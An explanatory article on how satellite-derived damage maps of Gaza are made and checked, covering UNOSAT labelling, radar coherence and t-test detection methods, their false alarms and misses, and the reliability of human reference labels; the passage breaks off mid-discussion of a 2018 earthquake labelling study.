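# Checking machine-made claims of war damage when nobody can inspect the ground

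## What does a satellite damage map claim, and what would it take to check it?

A damage map is a map or list of places or buildings that an analyst or a computer program has marked as damaged, usually after comparing satellite images from before and after an attack. Such maps supply many of the published figures on destruction in war zones that independent inspectors cannot reach. Since October 2023, the best-known ones have covered the Gaza Strip.

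Several kinds of organisation map or count war damage. Analysts at the United Nations Satellite Centre, UNOSAT, label damage by eye in commercial satellite photographs, which companies such as Planet Labs and Vantor sell. Corey Scher of the City University of New York and Jamon Van Den Hoek of Oregon State University use software to analyse satellite radar data. Human-rights groups, newsrooms and armies also make their own counts. *Satellite images reveal wide destruction in Gaza City*, a CNN report by Saifi and Bordeaux, compared images of 9 August and 5 September 2025 and found more than 1,800 buildings destroyed or damaged in and around the city. The Israeli military put the share of Gaza's buildings destroyed at 16 per cent at the end of May 2024, according to Ynet's *IDF says 16% of Gaza buildings destroyed; disputes higher UN figures*.

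### From one tower to a press figure

Mushtaha Tower was a 15-storey block of flats in the west of Gaza City. Reuters' *Israel's Gaza demolitions fuel concerns of permanent Palestinian removal* (2025) includes a satellite image from 4 September 2025 that shows the tower still standing. Earlier strikes had damaged its upper floors, but about three times the original 50 families were living there because residents had taken in displaced relatives. An Israeli air strike brought the tower down on 5 September. Reuters filmed two projectiles exploding at its base and the building collapsing in around six seconds. ABC News' *Israel levels Gaza high-rise tower near Palestinian civilian encampment* (2025) reports at least three projectiles, based on verified video. This evidence is about as good as any from a closed war zone, but the two reports still differ slightly on the number of projectiles.

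UNOSAT then counted the damaged structures in Gaza City, using images from 22 and 23 September, more than two weeks after Mushtaha Tower collapsed. Its analysts found 17,734 destroyed structures, 4,345 severely damaged, 11,201 moderately damaged and 7,941 possibly damaged, together about 83 per cent of all structures in the city. The tower should be one of the 17,734, but it is less clear whether its collapse raised the combined total. If the analysts had already marked it in July because of its upper floors, the collapse only moved it from one class to another.

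In its article on the tower, Reuters also reported that almost 80 per cent of Gaza's buildings, "roughly 247,195 structures", had been damaged or destroyed by July, and credited UNOSAT. UNOSAT's July count was 192,812 structures, about 78 per cent of the total. Dividing 192,812 by 0.78 gives 247,195, so the article's figure is almost certainly the number of all structures in Gaza, mistaken for the number damaged or destroyed. This overstated UNOSAT's count by about 54,000. Less than three weeks later, Reuters gave the same UN count as around 193,000.

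Amnesty International, in *Israel’s systematic destruction of high-rise buildings must be investigated as war crimes* (2026), seems to have made a similar but milder mistake. It describes the 83 per cent in Gaza City as a 37 per cent increase on the assessment of two months before. But UNOSAT's (2025) map, based on images of 11 October, shows only about 4,243 newly affected structures since July in the whole of Gaza governorate, on a base of roughly 47,000, so the total cannot have grown by anything like 37 per cent. That figure presumably covers only the structures classed as destroyed.

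Neither error has anything to do with satellites. They came in because a published damage figure bundles together several claims that are easy to confuse:

- Something changed at this spot.
- A building there suffered damage.
- The damage reached a certain degree.
- So many buildings suffered damage in all.
- A particular party caused it.

Each of these needs its own evidence, and excellent evidence for one may be worthless for another.

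### Something changed

To show change, an analyst needs at least two images of the same place, made in comparable ways. Two kinds of satellite provide them.

Optical satellites take photographs. The sharpest ones behind UNOSAT's October 2025 map have a resolution of 0.3 metres, meaning that each pixel covers a 0.3-metre square of ground. A house of 10 by 10 metres then fills about 1,100 pixels, enough for a person to make out a hole in the roof or a spread of rubble. Images this sharp can be months apart, because cloud and darkness block the view and customers generally have to order and pay for them. UNOSAT's image dates for 2025 are 25 February, 4 April, 8 July and 11 October, which leaves gaps of 38, 95 and 95 days. Planet Labs photographs most of the world's land nearly every day, but at a resolution of about 3 metres, so the same house fills only about a dozen pixels.

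Radar satellites send down bursts of microwaves and record the echo, day or night and through cloud. Researchers mostly use Sentinel-1, a European Space Agency mission whose data are free. Its measuring cells are roughly 5 by 20 metres, so the house that filled 1,100 pixels of a photograph takes up about one cell. One Sentinel-1 satellite repeats its path every 12 days, and two together do so every 6. From two passes, software can calculate radar coherence, a number from 0 to 1 for how similar the two radar images of a place are. Undisturbed concrete returns nearly the same echo each time, but a building that has shifted or collapsed returns a different one, so coherence drops. In *Mapping Conflict*, an interview from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, Van Den Hoek describes the pattern he and Scher look for as a "sharp, sudden, and sustained drop in stability".

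Scher says in the same interview that radar is sensitive to structure at the scale of centimetres and even millimetres. A movement that small can alter the echo of a whole cell, but radar does not show objects of that size, and the analyst cannot tell from the echo which part of the cell moved. Radar does have some sensitivity to damage on the side of a building, which a photograph from straight overhead will often miss, especially in streets as tightly built as Gaza City's. It is also faster. Scher told CBS News, for *Destruction in Gaza caused by Israel-Hamas war mapped using satellite data*, that analysing ordinary satellite photographs can take many weeks.

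### A building suffered damage, and this badly

A change in the radar echo does not always mean that a building was damaged. Scher and Van Den Hoek found that camps of displaced people caused false alarms because tents had gone up on previously stable ground and the radar detected the new structures. They learned the cause from reports on the ground. More radar data from the same satellite would not have identified it as simply.

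Mapmakers identify damaged buildings by laying building footprints, the outlines of buildings seen from above, over the changed pixels and marking the buildings that the changed area touches. This is imprecise with cells of 5 by 20 metres, because one cell can cover parts of two neighbouring houses and mapmakers may mark the intact one as damaged. A sharp photograph gives better evidence. The best evidence short of a visit is a photograph or video from the street that an investigator can tie to the exact address.

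Judging how severe the damage is poses a different problem. In their own version of this work, called battle damage assessment, military analysts distinguish physical damage (what has happened to the structure) from functional damage (whether the target can still function). They have often had trouble assessing functional damage. After the 1991 Gulf War, critics found that analysts had not reliably separated targets that were damaged but still usable from those that were out of action.

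The same gap between damage and use exists in homes. L'Orient Today's *After destroying Gaza's tallest tower, Israel expands its invasion into the city* describes the 20-storey al-Ghafri Tower, which Israeli forces first hit in November 2023. The strike tore open the upper floors and snapped the rooftop telecommunications mast in half. The building remained usable for most of its occupants, and hundreds of families and many businesses used it for almost two more years, until Israeli missiles levelled it on 15 September 2025. Conversely, a block with a sound roof may have no water and no usable stairs. An overhead image gives evidence about a building's structure, but its use can only be inferred.

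The housing figures depend on that inference. To estimate damaged homes, UNOSAT (2025) multiplies the number of housing units in each marked building by a fixed share: up to 100 per cent if the building is destroyed or severely damaged, 50 per cent if moderately damaged, and 20 per cent if possibly damaged. If analysts had classed Mushtaha Tower as moderately damaged in July 2025, the rule would have counted half its flats as damaged, at a time when the building was more crowded than ever. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for planning reconstruction, but nobody has looked at those flats, and the calculated total on the October map, "320,622 housing units", is more precise than its inputs.

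### Who did it

A satellite image of a destroyed building seldom shows who destroyed it. For Mushtaha Tower, the evidence of who did it comes from film of the projectiles striking, a resident's account of a telephone warning from an Israeli officer, and the Israeli military's explanation to Reuters that Hamas had "underground infrastructure" beneath the building. The military declined to give evidence for that explanation. Everyone involved accepts that Israel destroyed the tower, but they dispute its reason for doing so and whether the strike was lawful.

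Attributing damage can take more evidence than satellite images. To investigate 13 high-rise buildings, Amnesty International's researchers interviewed 16 former residents and other witnesses, verified more than 25 videos, analysed satellite images, and collected public statements by Israeli officials.

When an army denies responsibility, attribution depends on where its forces were at the time. The Intercept (2024) reported on damage in November 2023 to a Gaza City tower that housed the offices of the news agency AFP. The Israeli military insisted that there had been no strike on the building on 2 November. The journalists responded with camera footage of Israeli tanks nearby the day before, and with satellite images showing hundreds of tanks a few hundred metres north of the suspected firing area, where there had been none days earlier. This evidence places tanks within range of the tower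 but does not show that any of them fired. Attribution can be easy when the army acknowledges the destruction. BBC Verify published before-and-after images of Khuza'a, a town in southern Gaza, and the military said that it had demolished 1,200 buildings there.

### So many buildings in all

A count of damaged buildings is a claim about every building in an area, including those that nobody looked at closely, so it depends on how often the method misses damaged buildings and how often it flags undamaged ones. For example, a program might flag 170 buildings in a town of 1,000 where only 100 are damaged.

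| | Really damaged | Really undamaged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as damaged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four measures describe this table.

- **Prevalence** is the share of all buildings that are really damaged: 100 of 1,000, or 10 per cent.
- **Recall** is the share of damaged buildings that the program flags: 80 of 100, or 80 per cent. Remote-sensing specialists call it producer's accuracy.
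- The **false-positive rate** is the share of undamaged buildings that the program wrongly flags: 90 of 900, or 10 per cent.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged buildings that are really damaged: 80 of 170, or 47 per cent. Remote-sensing specialists call it user's accuracy.

The program classifies 890 of 1,000 buildings correctly, but a map that flagged nothing would classify 900 correctly, because only 100 are damaged. A reader who took the program's 170 flags as a count of damaged buildings would overstate their number by 70 per cent.

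If the same program maps a town where 800 of 1,000 buildings are damaged, with the same recall and false-positive rate, it flags 640 of the 800 damaged buildings and 20 of the 200 sound ones. Precision rises to 97 per cent, but the count is now too low, at 660 instead of 800. The same error rates now apply to different numbers of damaged and sound buildings, so false alarms outnumber misses when few buildings are damaged, and the reverse is true when most are. A single accuracy figure from one place is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a count elsewhere, or even in the same place a year later, when more buildings are damaged.

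### Three ways to have no ground truth

No one who maps Gaza has the data in the table's "really" columns. Those columns show ground truth, the actual condition of each building, which in practice people know only through imperfect observation. Mappers instead have reference data, the labels they score a map against, which may be wrong. Agreement, the rate at which a map matches its reference data, equals accuracy only if the reference is right. Van Den Hoek told GIJN that he and Scher compare their maps with the UN's and with places that journalists have located from photographs and video. These comparisons are sensible, but they measure agreement rather than accuracy.

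People in the field often say that there is "no ground truth" for a war zone, and they can mean quite different things.

A satellite damage map may be marked as not validated in the field because nobody can get in. The UN's maps of Gaza have carried this warning from the beginning. *Damage density in the Gaza Strip* (2023), made by the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, from an image of 19 October 2023, carried a note that it included no count of damaged buildings and had not been validated by observations on the ground. UNOSAT's October 2025 map gave a count of 198,273 structures but still carried the caveat that it had "not yet been validated in the field". Even the owners of buildings cannot always check them. According to UN News' *Gaza* (2026), UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, had received reports of demolitions since the October 2025 ceasefire at schools and other UN facilities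 in areas under Israeli military control. It could not verify them because of access restrictions.

A damage map can also be hard to check because there is no agreed definition of damage, and access to the ground would not solve that. Of the 198,273 structures on the October 2025 map, 23,836 were only "possibly damaged". Including them, 81 per cent of Gaza's structures count as damaged. Without them the share is about 71 per cent, and if only destroyed structures count it is about 50 per cent. All three percentages come from the same analysts looking at the same images. The definition also affects the apparent trend. UN News reported that the number of destroyed structures had risen by 9 per cent since the ceasefire, but the share of structures with any damage had barely moved, at 82 per cent as of June 2026 according to OCHA's *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot* (2026). Buildings already counted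 as damaged had got worse. AIOCP's *The Integrated National Damage Assessment System* (2026), a survey of Gaza's housing, uses its own classes: partially damaged, totally damaged, and levelled to the ground. An inspector on the ground would have to choose between these schemes before recording any damage.

Or they may mean that no good record exists of how things stood before the war. UNOSAT's housing estimates rest on data from 2017, which cannot describe the Italian Tower, a 17-storey complex on Amnesty International's list of towers whose reconstruction dates from 2023. The number of buildings is also in doubt. The Israeli military, working from its own aerial mapping in the year before the war, counted 453,188, of which 235,427 were temporary structures such as sheds and tents. UNOSAT's percentages imply a total of about 247,000, which matches neither that count nor the military's count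 of permanent buildings alone, 217,761. So two parties could agree on which buildings were destroyed and still publish different percentages, and visiting the ruins would not tell them which total to use.

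## How does software find war damage in satellite images, and what can fool it?

Software that maps war damage marks a place as damaged when a measured property has changed by more than a threshold since before the fighting. Some programs measure the phase of the radar echo, some its strength, and others use high-resolution photographs. All of these methods pick up things other than damage and miss some real damage, mostly for physical reasons.

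### Radar coherence

A radar satellite records the strength and phase of the echo from each cell on the ground. Phase is the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo arrives. Sentinel-1 uses a wavelength of 5.6 centimetres, and because the signal travels out and back, a wall that moves 2.8 centimetres towards the satellite shifts the phase by a full cycle. Radar can therefore detect movements far smaller than its cells.

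To calculate coherence, software takes a small window of neighbouring cells in two images and combines them:

γ = |Σ S₁S₂*| / √(Σ|S₁|² × Σ|S₂|²)

S₁ and S₂ are the values of one cell in the first and second image, written as complex numbers to record both strength and phase. The asterisk reverses the sign of the second phase, so the phase of the product S₁S₂* is the difference in phase between the two dates. The sums run over the window. Suppose the window contains four cells with equally strong echoes. If all four phases shift by 30 degrees, the products point the same way and γ is 1. If they shift by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the products cancel and γ is 0. Coherence therefore stays high when a whole block sinks evenly, and falls when its parts move differently, as they do in a collapse.

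Coherence also falls for reasons unrelated to war. It decays as more time passes between the two images, varies with the season, and drops when the satellite passes at a slightly different position. After an earthquake, mapmakers commonly compare one coherence image from before with one that spans the event. A war lasts longer, so Scher and Van Den Hoek (2025), in *Active InSAR monitoring of building damage in Gaza during the Israel-Hamas War*, built a procedure that holds these effects roughly constant over many months. (InSAR, or interferometric synthetic aperture radar, compares the phases of radar images.) They calculated more than 3,200 coherence images from 321 Sentinel-1 images.

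For each wartime image, their software forms pairs with up to 25 images from before the war, calculates the coherence of each pair, and averages the results pixel by pixel. It then does the same for a stand-in, an image from about a year earlier that the satellite took from nearly the same position. The stand-in's partners are also pre-war images, and the researchers matched the gaps in days between the two sets of pairs. Both averages therefore contain a similar amount of ordinary decay at a similar time of year, and the main difference left is that one of them reaches into the war. The software then calculates two numbers for each pixel:

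Δγ = average wartime coherence − average pre-war coherence

z = Δγ / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the pre-war coherence

The program marks a pixel as damaged if Δγ is below a fixed negative threshold, k, and z is below −2. Suppose, using invented numbers, that k is −0.2 and a pixel's coherence has fallen from 0.60 to 0.35. Δγ is then −0.25, which is below k. If σ is 0.05, z is −5 and the program marks the pixel. If σ is 0.15, z is −1.7 and the program does not mark it, because changes of that size were fairly common there before the war.

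The same arithmetic produces the monitoring mask, which removes places that vary too much to monitor. The mask keeps a pixel only if a drop of exactly k would be at least two standard deviations, so with k at −0.2 the pixel needs a σ of 0.1 or less. Any drop larger than k in the remaining pixels therefore passes the z-score test, which makes the test redundant there.

About 14 per cent of Gaza's buildings fall outside the mask, so the program does not monitor them. Most are scattered houses at the edges of towns and among fields. Average pre-war coherence in these places was 0.24, against 0.50 in monitored places, and buildings covered only 2.7 per cent of the ground, against 18.9 per cent. The program flagged 86 per cent of UNOSAT's damage points in monitored places but only 75 per cent of all UNOSAT's points. The mask also affects the headline percentage. The program found damage to 67.8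 per cent of monitored buildings but 57.9 per cent of all buildings, because the second figure counts every building outside the mask as undamaged.

Scher and Van Den Hoek also require a second detection within the following month. Around 80 per cent of first detections had one within 31 days, and all of them had one by the end of the study. The last figure is weak evidence that the detections were war damage, because the program always compares the present with the pre-war period, so any permanent change, including a finished building site, will keep producing detections. The filter therefore removes temporary changes, such as the effects of a wet week, but not lasting ones, such as a new roof. They left it out when they calculated their published scores because they wanted to know how the method performs in near-real time.

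The software can produce a map within hours of receiving an image, but images of Gaza may now arrive later than they used to. *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* (Williams, 2026), an analysis for the investigative group Bellingcat, found an apparent 24-hour delay in the free European data. Conflict Ecology's *Building Damage Assessment Portal* (2026), which Scher and Van Den Hoek's laboratory runs, has since applied an adapted version of the method to Iran and Lebanon.

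### Coherence with a p-value

Racek, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war*, measure coherence only between each image and the next one, taken 12 days later, and look for a sudden fall in coherence from one 12-day period to the next. For each pixel, they fit a smooth trend to these changes by median regression, which a few extreme values barely affect, and then judge how far each change lies below the trend.

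To judge that, they need to know how noisy the pixel normally is. A building's collapse produces an extreme value, which would inflate an ordinary standard deviation and make the collapse harder to detect. They instead use a robust estimator, Qn, which ranks the distances between all pairs of values from smallest to largest and picks one about a quarter of the way up. Using that noise level and assuming a normal distribution, they calculate a p-value, the probability that noise alone would produce a drop at least this large.

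Several pixels usually cover a building, so the researchers combine them with a weighted harmonic mean:

p(building) = Σw / Σ(w/p)

Here w is each pixel's weight, based on how much of the building it covers. If four equally weighted pixels have p-values of 0.001, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, their ordinary average is 0.375, which suggests nothing happened, but their harmonic mean is 0.004. One strongly changed corner is therefore enough to flag the whole building. This helps detect a bomb strike that destroyed only that corner, but it also causes a false alarm if the change was a crane standing there.

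This version can detect destruction from a single new image, but it cannot check that the change lasts. In the next period it compares two images of the same rubble, which mostly lies still, so coherence recovers. Scher and Van Den Hoek's signal persists because they keep comparing new images with pre-war ones.

A p-value of 0.001 means that noise would produce a drop that large once in a thousand tries. It does not mean a 99.9 per cent chance that the building is gone, although Racek and colleagues call their p-values a measure of "the likelihood of destruction". Their Gaza study has 859,502 building pixels, so a cut-off of 0.001 would flag about 860 of them in every 12-day period even if nothing were damaged. The detection needs no training data, but the researchers used labelled damage to choose their cut-offs, first in Beirut after the 2020 port explosion and then in Mariupol, and applied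 the Mariupol value to Gaza.

### The strength of the echo

Backscatter, the strength of the returned signal, is a simpler quantity. It needs no phase, so software can keep the images at 10 metres per pixel, whereas the coherence images of Gaza have pixels of 40 metres. Ballinger (2024), in *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery*, applies one of the oldest tools in statistics to it. For each pixel, the Pixel-Wise T-Test compares the average backscatter before the war with the average in a later window. In the usual textbook form:

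t = (m₂ − m₁) / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

m₁ and m₂ are the two averages, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images behind them, and s is the combined standard deviation. A year of pre-war data gives about 30 images and a two-month window gives about 5. The square root then comes to 0.48, and the 99 per cent threshold for t is about 2.7, so the average has to shift by only about 1.3 standard deviations.

Damage can weaken or strengthen a building's echo, so Ballinger uses the absolute value of t. A free-standing house often returns a strong echo because the signal bounces off the street and then off the wall, back towards the satellite. That echo weakens when the house falls. A warehouse with a flat roof reflects most of the signal away, and its echo strengthens when the roof turns into rough debris.

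He calculates the t-value four times per pixel. Sentinel-1 passes over on northbound and southbound tracks, and on each pass it records the echo in two polarisations, the vertical and horizontal orientations of the returning wave. The pixel's score is the largest of the four t-values, which helps to catch damage that shows up from only one side but also produces more false alarms. A test at the 99 per cent level wrongly flags 1 per cent of undisturbed pixels. If the four tests are independent, the chance that none of them flags an undisturbed pixel is 0.99⁴, or 96.1 per cent, so at least one test will flag about 3.9 per cent of undisturbed pixels. For 100,000 intact houses of one pixel each, that is 3,900 false alarms instead of 1,000. Bringing the rate back to 1 per cent would take a threshold of about 3.3.

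The four tests are not fully independent, since both polarisations on one pass share the same weather, and this pulls the real false-positive rate back towards 1 per cent. The formula also assumes that the images within each period are independent. Five consecutive images from a wet winter are not, and this pushes the rate up. The formula therefore does not give the real rate. Ballinger mentions the 99 per cent level as an option, but the scores he reports come from thresholds he tuned on UNOSAT labels.

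A newer release, the software package *Pixel-Wise T-Test*, keeps the basic test and enlarges the benchmark from 633,199 building outlines in 12 places to 873,072 in 23. Its examples use a window of one month instead of two, which gives two or three images after the attack. With three images, the average has to shift by about 1.7 standard deviations to reach the 99 per cent level. The shorter window produces a map sooner but misses more of the lighter damage. According to a commentary from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Bellingcat's radar damage tool uses the same test.

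### Programs that learn from examples

In the methods so far, a researcher decides what damage should look like in the data, whereas a trained model learns this from labelled examples. Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2024) trained a model on backscatter in *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine*. For each place, they took a year of images from before the invasion and a later three-month window. They calculated seven statistics, such as the mean, maximum and skewness, for each period in each of two polarisations, which gave 28 numbers per place. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees (50 in this case), on places that UNOSAT had marked as destroyed or severely damaged. They used the same places before the invasion as examples of no damage.

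Most work with neural networks uses sharp photographs. Programs once compared such photographs pixel by pixel, but *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* (2024) explains that this works poorly at high resolution because brightness varies too much with the light and with how the satellite took the picture. For example, a shadow that has moved three metres changes a hundred pixels. A convolutional neural network passes small grids of numbers, called filters, over the photographs, and training adjusts the filters until the output matches the labels. With enough examples, the network can learn to ignore moved shadows and recognise the grey speckle of rubble as damage.

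Enough training examples of war damage are hard to get. The standard training set, xBD, has over 850,000 labelled building outlines, but all of them come from natural disasters. In 2021, Hannes Mueller and colleagues trained a network on UN labels for Syria, using the fact that wrecked buildings tend to stay wrecked while fighting continues. It did well in cities it had trained on, but a version trained only on Aleppo did little better than guessing in Raqqa. Images are also expensive. At the price Ballinger quotes, new sharp images of all of Ukraine would cost $13.9 million, and clouds would cover part of them.

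Photographs provide more detail than radar. *Time-series satellite remote sensing reveals gradually increasing war damage*, a study of Gaza up to March 2024, uses a network that sorts buildings into four grades, from slightly damaged to destroyed, while the radar methods above give only a yes or no. Some recent systems try to get the benefits of both by combining them. GIS Resources' *Researchers Integrate Optical and Radar Satellite Data for Conflict Damage Detection* (2026) describes a March 2026 study that does this in Ukraine. Other researchers are testing embeddings, compact numerical summaries that a large general-purpose model computes for each patch of ground. Embeddings are less sensitive to temporary changes in the background, but they weren't designed specifically to detect war damage.

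### Changes that are not war damage

Construction can cause false alarms because it changes a site about as much as a bomb does. It covers the surfaces that used to return the radar echo, and the phase changes at random. Scher and Van Den Hoek traced some of their false alarms to a neighbourhood in Gaza where many houses still had open roofs in April 2021. The roofs were finished by May 2022, and solar panels were added later. The program reported these improvements as damage when it was run on a period before the war.

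Dietrich and colleagues guard against this by counting a building as damaged only if its score passes the threshold in some window after the invasion and in none of the four windows during the year before it. This permanently excludes a house built in 2021, so the count misses it if a shell hits it in 2022. The rule also doesn't prevent false alarms from houses that people build or repair during the war. And because each building has eight wartime windows and needs to pass the threshold in only one, false alarms accumulate, as they do across four t-tests.

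Crops tend to hide damage in one radar measurement, coherence, and to cause false alarms in the other, echo strength. Leaves and stems move by centimetres between passes, so coherence over farmland is low and erratic even in peacetime, and it drops little when a house among orchards collapses. Echo strength is steadier, but it changes when a farmer ploughs, irrigates or harvests. Dietrich and colleagues' map of Chernihiv shows false damage in the fields outside the city, which they remove by keeping only the pixels that overlap building outlines. Rain and snow change the echo everywhere at once. Gaza's rain falls between October and May and the war began in October, so it makes sense to compare each wartime image with one from the same season.

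Limiting the analysis to building outlines removes the false alarms that displaced people's tents cause on open land. This works less well when families camp in the yard of an intact school, because one 40-metre pixel can cover both the yard and part of the school.

Military earthworks are harder to deal with. The Israeli army built checkpoints and fortifications in Gaza, including some along the Netzarim and Philadelphi corridors. Scher and Van Den Hoek argue that these should not register as damage, because their program compares new images only with pre-war ones and will already have marked the ground as damaged before the army built on it. This holds where destruction came first, but if bulldozers raise a bank of earth beside a house that is still standing, the earthwork is the first change in the pixel and the house can be marked as damaged too.

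In busy places, the program can instead miss real damage. Trains, aircraft and stacks of containers come and go, so the echo at a station or an airport varies widely in normal times. The t-test divides by that variation, which prevents false alarms but also means that a strike there has to change the echo much more before the program reports it.

### When the measurement is blurred or displaced

Coherence is a comparison across a window of cells, so a coherence map has lower resolution than the images it is made from. The Gaza maps have a pixel spacing of 40 metres and a nominal resolution of 80. Each pixel covers 1,600 square metres, ten times the area of the average building outline in Gaza. Scher and Van Den Hoek count a building as damaged if marked pixels cover at least 99 per cent of its outline. This rule excludes a building that straddles a marked and an unmarked pixel, but it counts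 every building entirely inside a marked pixel as damaged, even if it is intact. In Ballinger's data, 98 per cent of buildings are smaller than one of these 40-metre pixels, and 26 per cent are smaller than even the 10-metre pixels he uses.

Mixed pixels also hide damage. When a pixel contains a house, a lemon grove and a track, the house produces only part of the echo, so its collapse changes the echo less than it would if the house filled the pixel. Scher and Van Den Hoek found that buildings covered a median of 34 per cent of the pixel at the UNOSAT damage points they detected, and 19 per cent at those they missed.

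Ballinger's false alarms tend to lie close to damaged buildings, probably in part because of blurring. Half of them are within 31 metres of a building that UNOSAT marked as damaged, while the median distance for buildings he correctly left unmarked is 175 metres. He also suggests that rubble and fire may have changed the ground nearby, or that the neighbouring buildings may really be damaged on a side that UNOSAT's analysts could not see. Which explanation is right affects which alarms count as errors, but radar alone cannot separate them.

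Radar images also show the tops of tall buildings in the wrong place. Radar positions echoes by how long they take to return, and a tower's roof is closer to the satellite than its base, so the roof appears on the ground in front of the building. At Sentinel-1's viewing angles, the roof of a 45-metre tower appears roughly 40 to 80 metres from its true position. When a block like Mushtaha Tower falls, part of the change can show up over neighbouring houses.

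A change in the satellite's position can also look like damage. Because of a thruster fault in April 2024, Sentinel-1A's controllers let it stray further from its usual track, in some cases by several hundred metres more than average. From a different position, the signals from the many small reflectors inside each cell add up differently, and coherence drops across a whole city even with no new damage. Scher and Van Den Hoek used only 61 of the 97 wartime images, partly to avoid these passes and partly to save computing time.

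### Damage that gives no signal

Radar picks up some of the façade damage that overhead photographs miss, but Sentinel-1's radar points roughly east on one track and west on the other, so walls that face north or south return less of the signal. None of the satellite measurements covered here can directly detect a burnt-out stairwell behind intact walls.

The coherence method also cannot show damage getting worse. Scher and Van Den Hoek give the example of a mosque in Beit Lahia, in northern Gaza, which BBC photographs show deteriorating over the first six weeks of the war. Their program marked the site once and did not register the later damage. This problem grows as a war goes on. Such a map would largely miss the demolition of already damaged buildings since the October 2025 ceasefire.

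### Missing and wrong outlines

Every building count also depends on the building outlines that researchers lay over the satellite image. Ballinger uses a set that Microsoft made by running a neural network on satellite photographs. In Europe and the Middle East, the network finds about 85 per cent of buildings, and about 5 per cent of its outlines are not buildings. He removed many very small outlines that turned out to be cars or garden sheds. Damage to a building without an outline is not counted. Dietrich and colleagues show a case in Chernihiv where their program correctly detected damage that was left out of the count for this reason. They also exclude outlines under 50 square metres, which reduces the number in Ukraine from 26.5 million to about 15 million.

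The other main source of building outlines is OpenStreetMap, a world map made by volunteers. Racek and colleagues used the map as it stood in May 2023, before the war, and got 172,916 buildings in Gaza. Scher and Van Den Hoek used it after volunteers had spent months completing it from pre-war photographs, and got 330,079.

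## How reliable are the human labels that damage maps are scored against?

Ballinger, Dietrich and colleagues, and Scher and Van Den Hoek all used UNOSAT's labels to train, tune or score their programs. These labels record what analysts thought they saw in photographs taken from above. Other people who labelled the same buildings from sharper photographs have often disagreed with UNOSAT's labels, mostly on buildings that were damaged but still standing.

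### How analysts label a building

UNOSAT's July 2025 map uses images from 20 dates. Fourteen have a resolution of 0.3 metres, while the other six, including the first dates of the war, have a resolution of 0.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, each house covers only a little over a third as many pixels.

UNOSAT's analysts compare each new image with ones from May and September 2023 and with earlier images from the war. They class each building they judge damaged as destroyed, severely damaged or moderately damaged. They also use debris and similar clues to set a confidence level. In UNOSAT's *ArcGIS REST Services Directory*, the technical index to its online maps, the levels include "very high", "medium" and "uncertain".

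Analysts need a good earlier image or survey to compare against. According to UNOSAT's *Preliminary Satellite-Based Comprehensive Damage Assessment Report* (2023) on the earthquake in Syria, analysts could separate earthquake damage from old war damage only in places where UNOSAT had already mapped the war damage. Late images can also cause errors, because analysts may mistake a site that residents have cleared for one that the war destroyed. For this reason, the atlas of UNOSAT labels for 16 Syrian towns and cities in CEOBS's *Eight Year Anniversary of the Syrian Civil War* uses images from soon after the last major fighting in each place.

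UNOSAT's method sheet for Gaza does not list the signs that distinguish one damage class from the next. The closest published guide is the *Building Damage Assessment Chapter* (2018), which UNOSAT contributed to. It comes from IWG-SEM, a working group on satellite-based emergency mapping. The table sets the guide's signs beside UNOSAT's classes, on the assumption that UNOSAT's "severe" and "moderate" roughly correspond to the guide's "major" and "minor".

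| UNOSAT's class in Gaza | Nearest visible signs in the guide |
|---|---|
| Destroyed | More than half the building has collapsed, or part of it has collapsed to the ground floor; the original structure is no longer recognisable |
| Severely damaged | Part of the roof has collapsed and walls have seriously failed |
| Moderately damaged | The roof is largely intact but has lost tiles or a chimney, or large amounts of rubble surround the building |
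| Possibly damaged | Small traces of debris lie nearby, or the image is too poor to judge |

These signs can be faint at satellite resolution. In the guide's example, a partly collapsed roof is recognisable in a drone photograph but appears only as black spots in the satellite image. The guide therefore recommends separating major from minor damage only in images with a resolution of about 0.1 metres, which normally come from aircraft or drones. UNOSAT separates severe from moderate damage in images three to five times coarser. The distinction affects its housing estimates, which weight the two classes differently.

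UNOSAT automatically labels a structure in Gaza "possibly damaged" if it is within 75 metres of an impact crater or 15 metres of a damaged building, whether or not anyone has seen damage to the structure itself. A 75-metre radius covers about 1.8 hectares, so at Gaza's average density of roughly 680 structures per square kilometre, a single crater would mark about a dozen. Many of them may well have broken windows or holes from fragments, and the rule is sensible for telling aid agencies where to look.

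UNOSAT's "possible" damage class is less suitable for scoring a program. Radar software with 40-metre pixels also tends to mark the buildings next to a destroyed house. If the reference data include the "possible" class, many of those buildings will count as correct detections, although nobody has seen any damage to them. UNOSAT also doesn't use the class everywhere. For Jenin Camp in the West Bank, UNOSAT (2026) counted 209 destroyed, 118 severely damaged and 353 moderately damaged structures. These add up to its total of 680, so no structures were classed as "possible". A researcher who pools labels from Gaza and Jenin therefore has to drop that class first.

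### Why the classes are not engineering judgements

Labels made from satellite images can miss damage that affects whether a building can still carry its load. The humanitarian research group REACH (2022) produced a handout for damage surveys in north-west Syria. One of its grades covers light cracks, holes in walls that carry no load, and deep cracks on the inner side of the roof slab, as long as the steel reinforcing bars have not broken. Satellite images don't show the inner side of a roof slab. A building with cracked columns can look sound from above, while a visible hole in a roof may be quite easy to repair. The IWG-SEM guide therefore calls its lowest class "no visible damage" and warns that such buildings may still be damaged. In Yemen, according to UN-Habitat's *Satellite Damage Assessments*, earlier ground checks suggested three to eight times as much damage as the satellite labels.

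Labels for buildings between "intact" and "destroyed" are the least reliable. Cotrufo, Sandu and colleagues (2018), in *Building damage assessment scale tailored to remote sensing vertical imagery*, examined labels that the European Union's emergency mapping service, Copernicus EMS, made after the August 2016 earthquake in central Italy. The service's analysts had a few hours to read a satellite image with 0.5-metre resolution. The researchers relabelled the same 529 buildings, in five settlements, with no deadline, using aerial photographs from the same day with 0.1-metre resolution.

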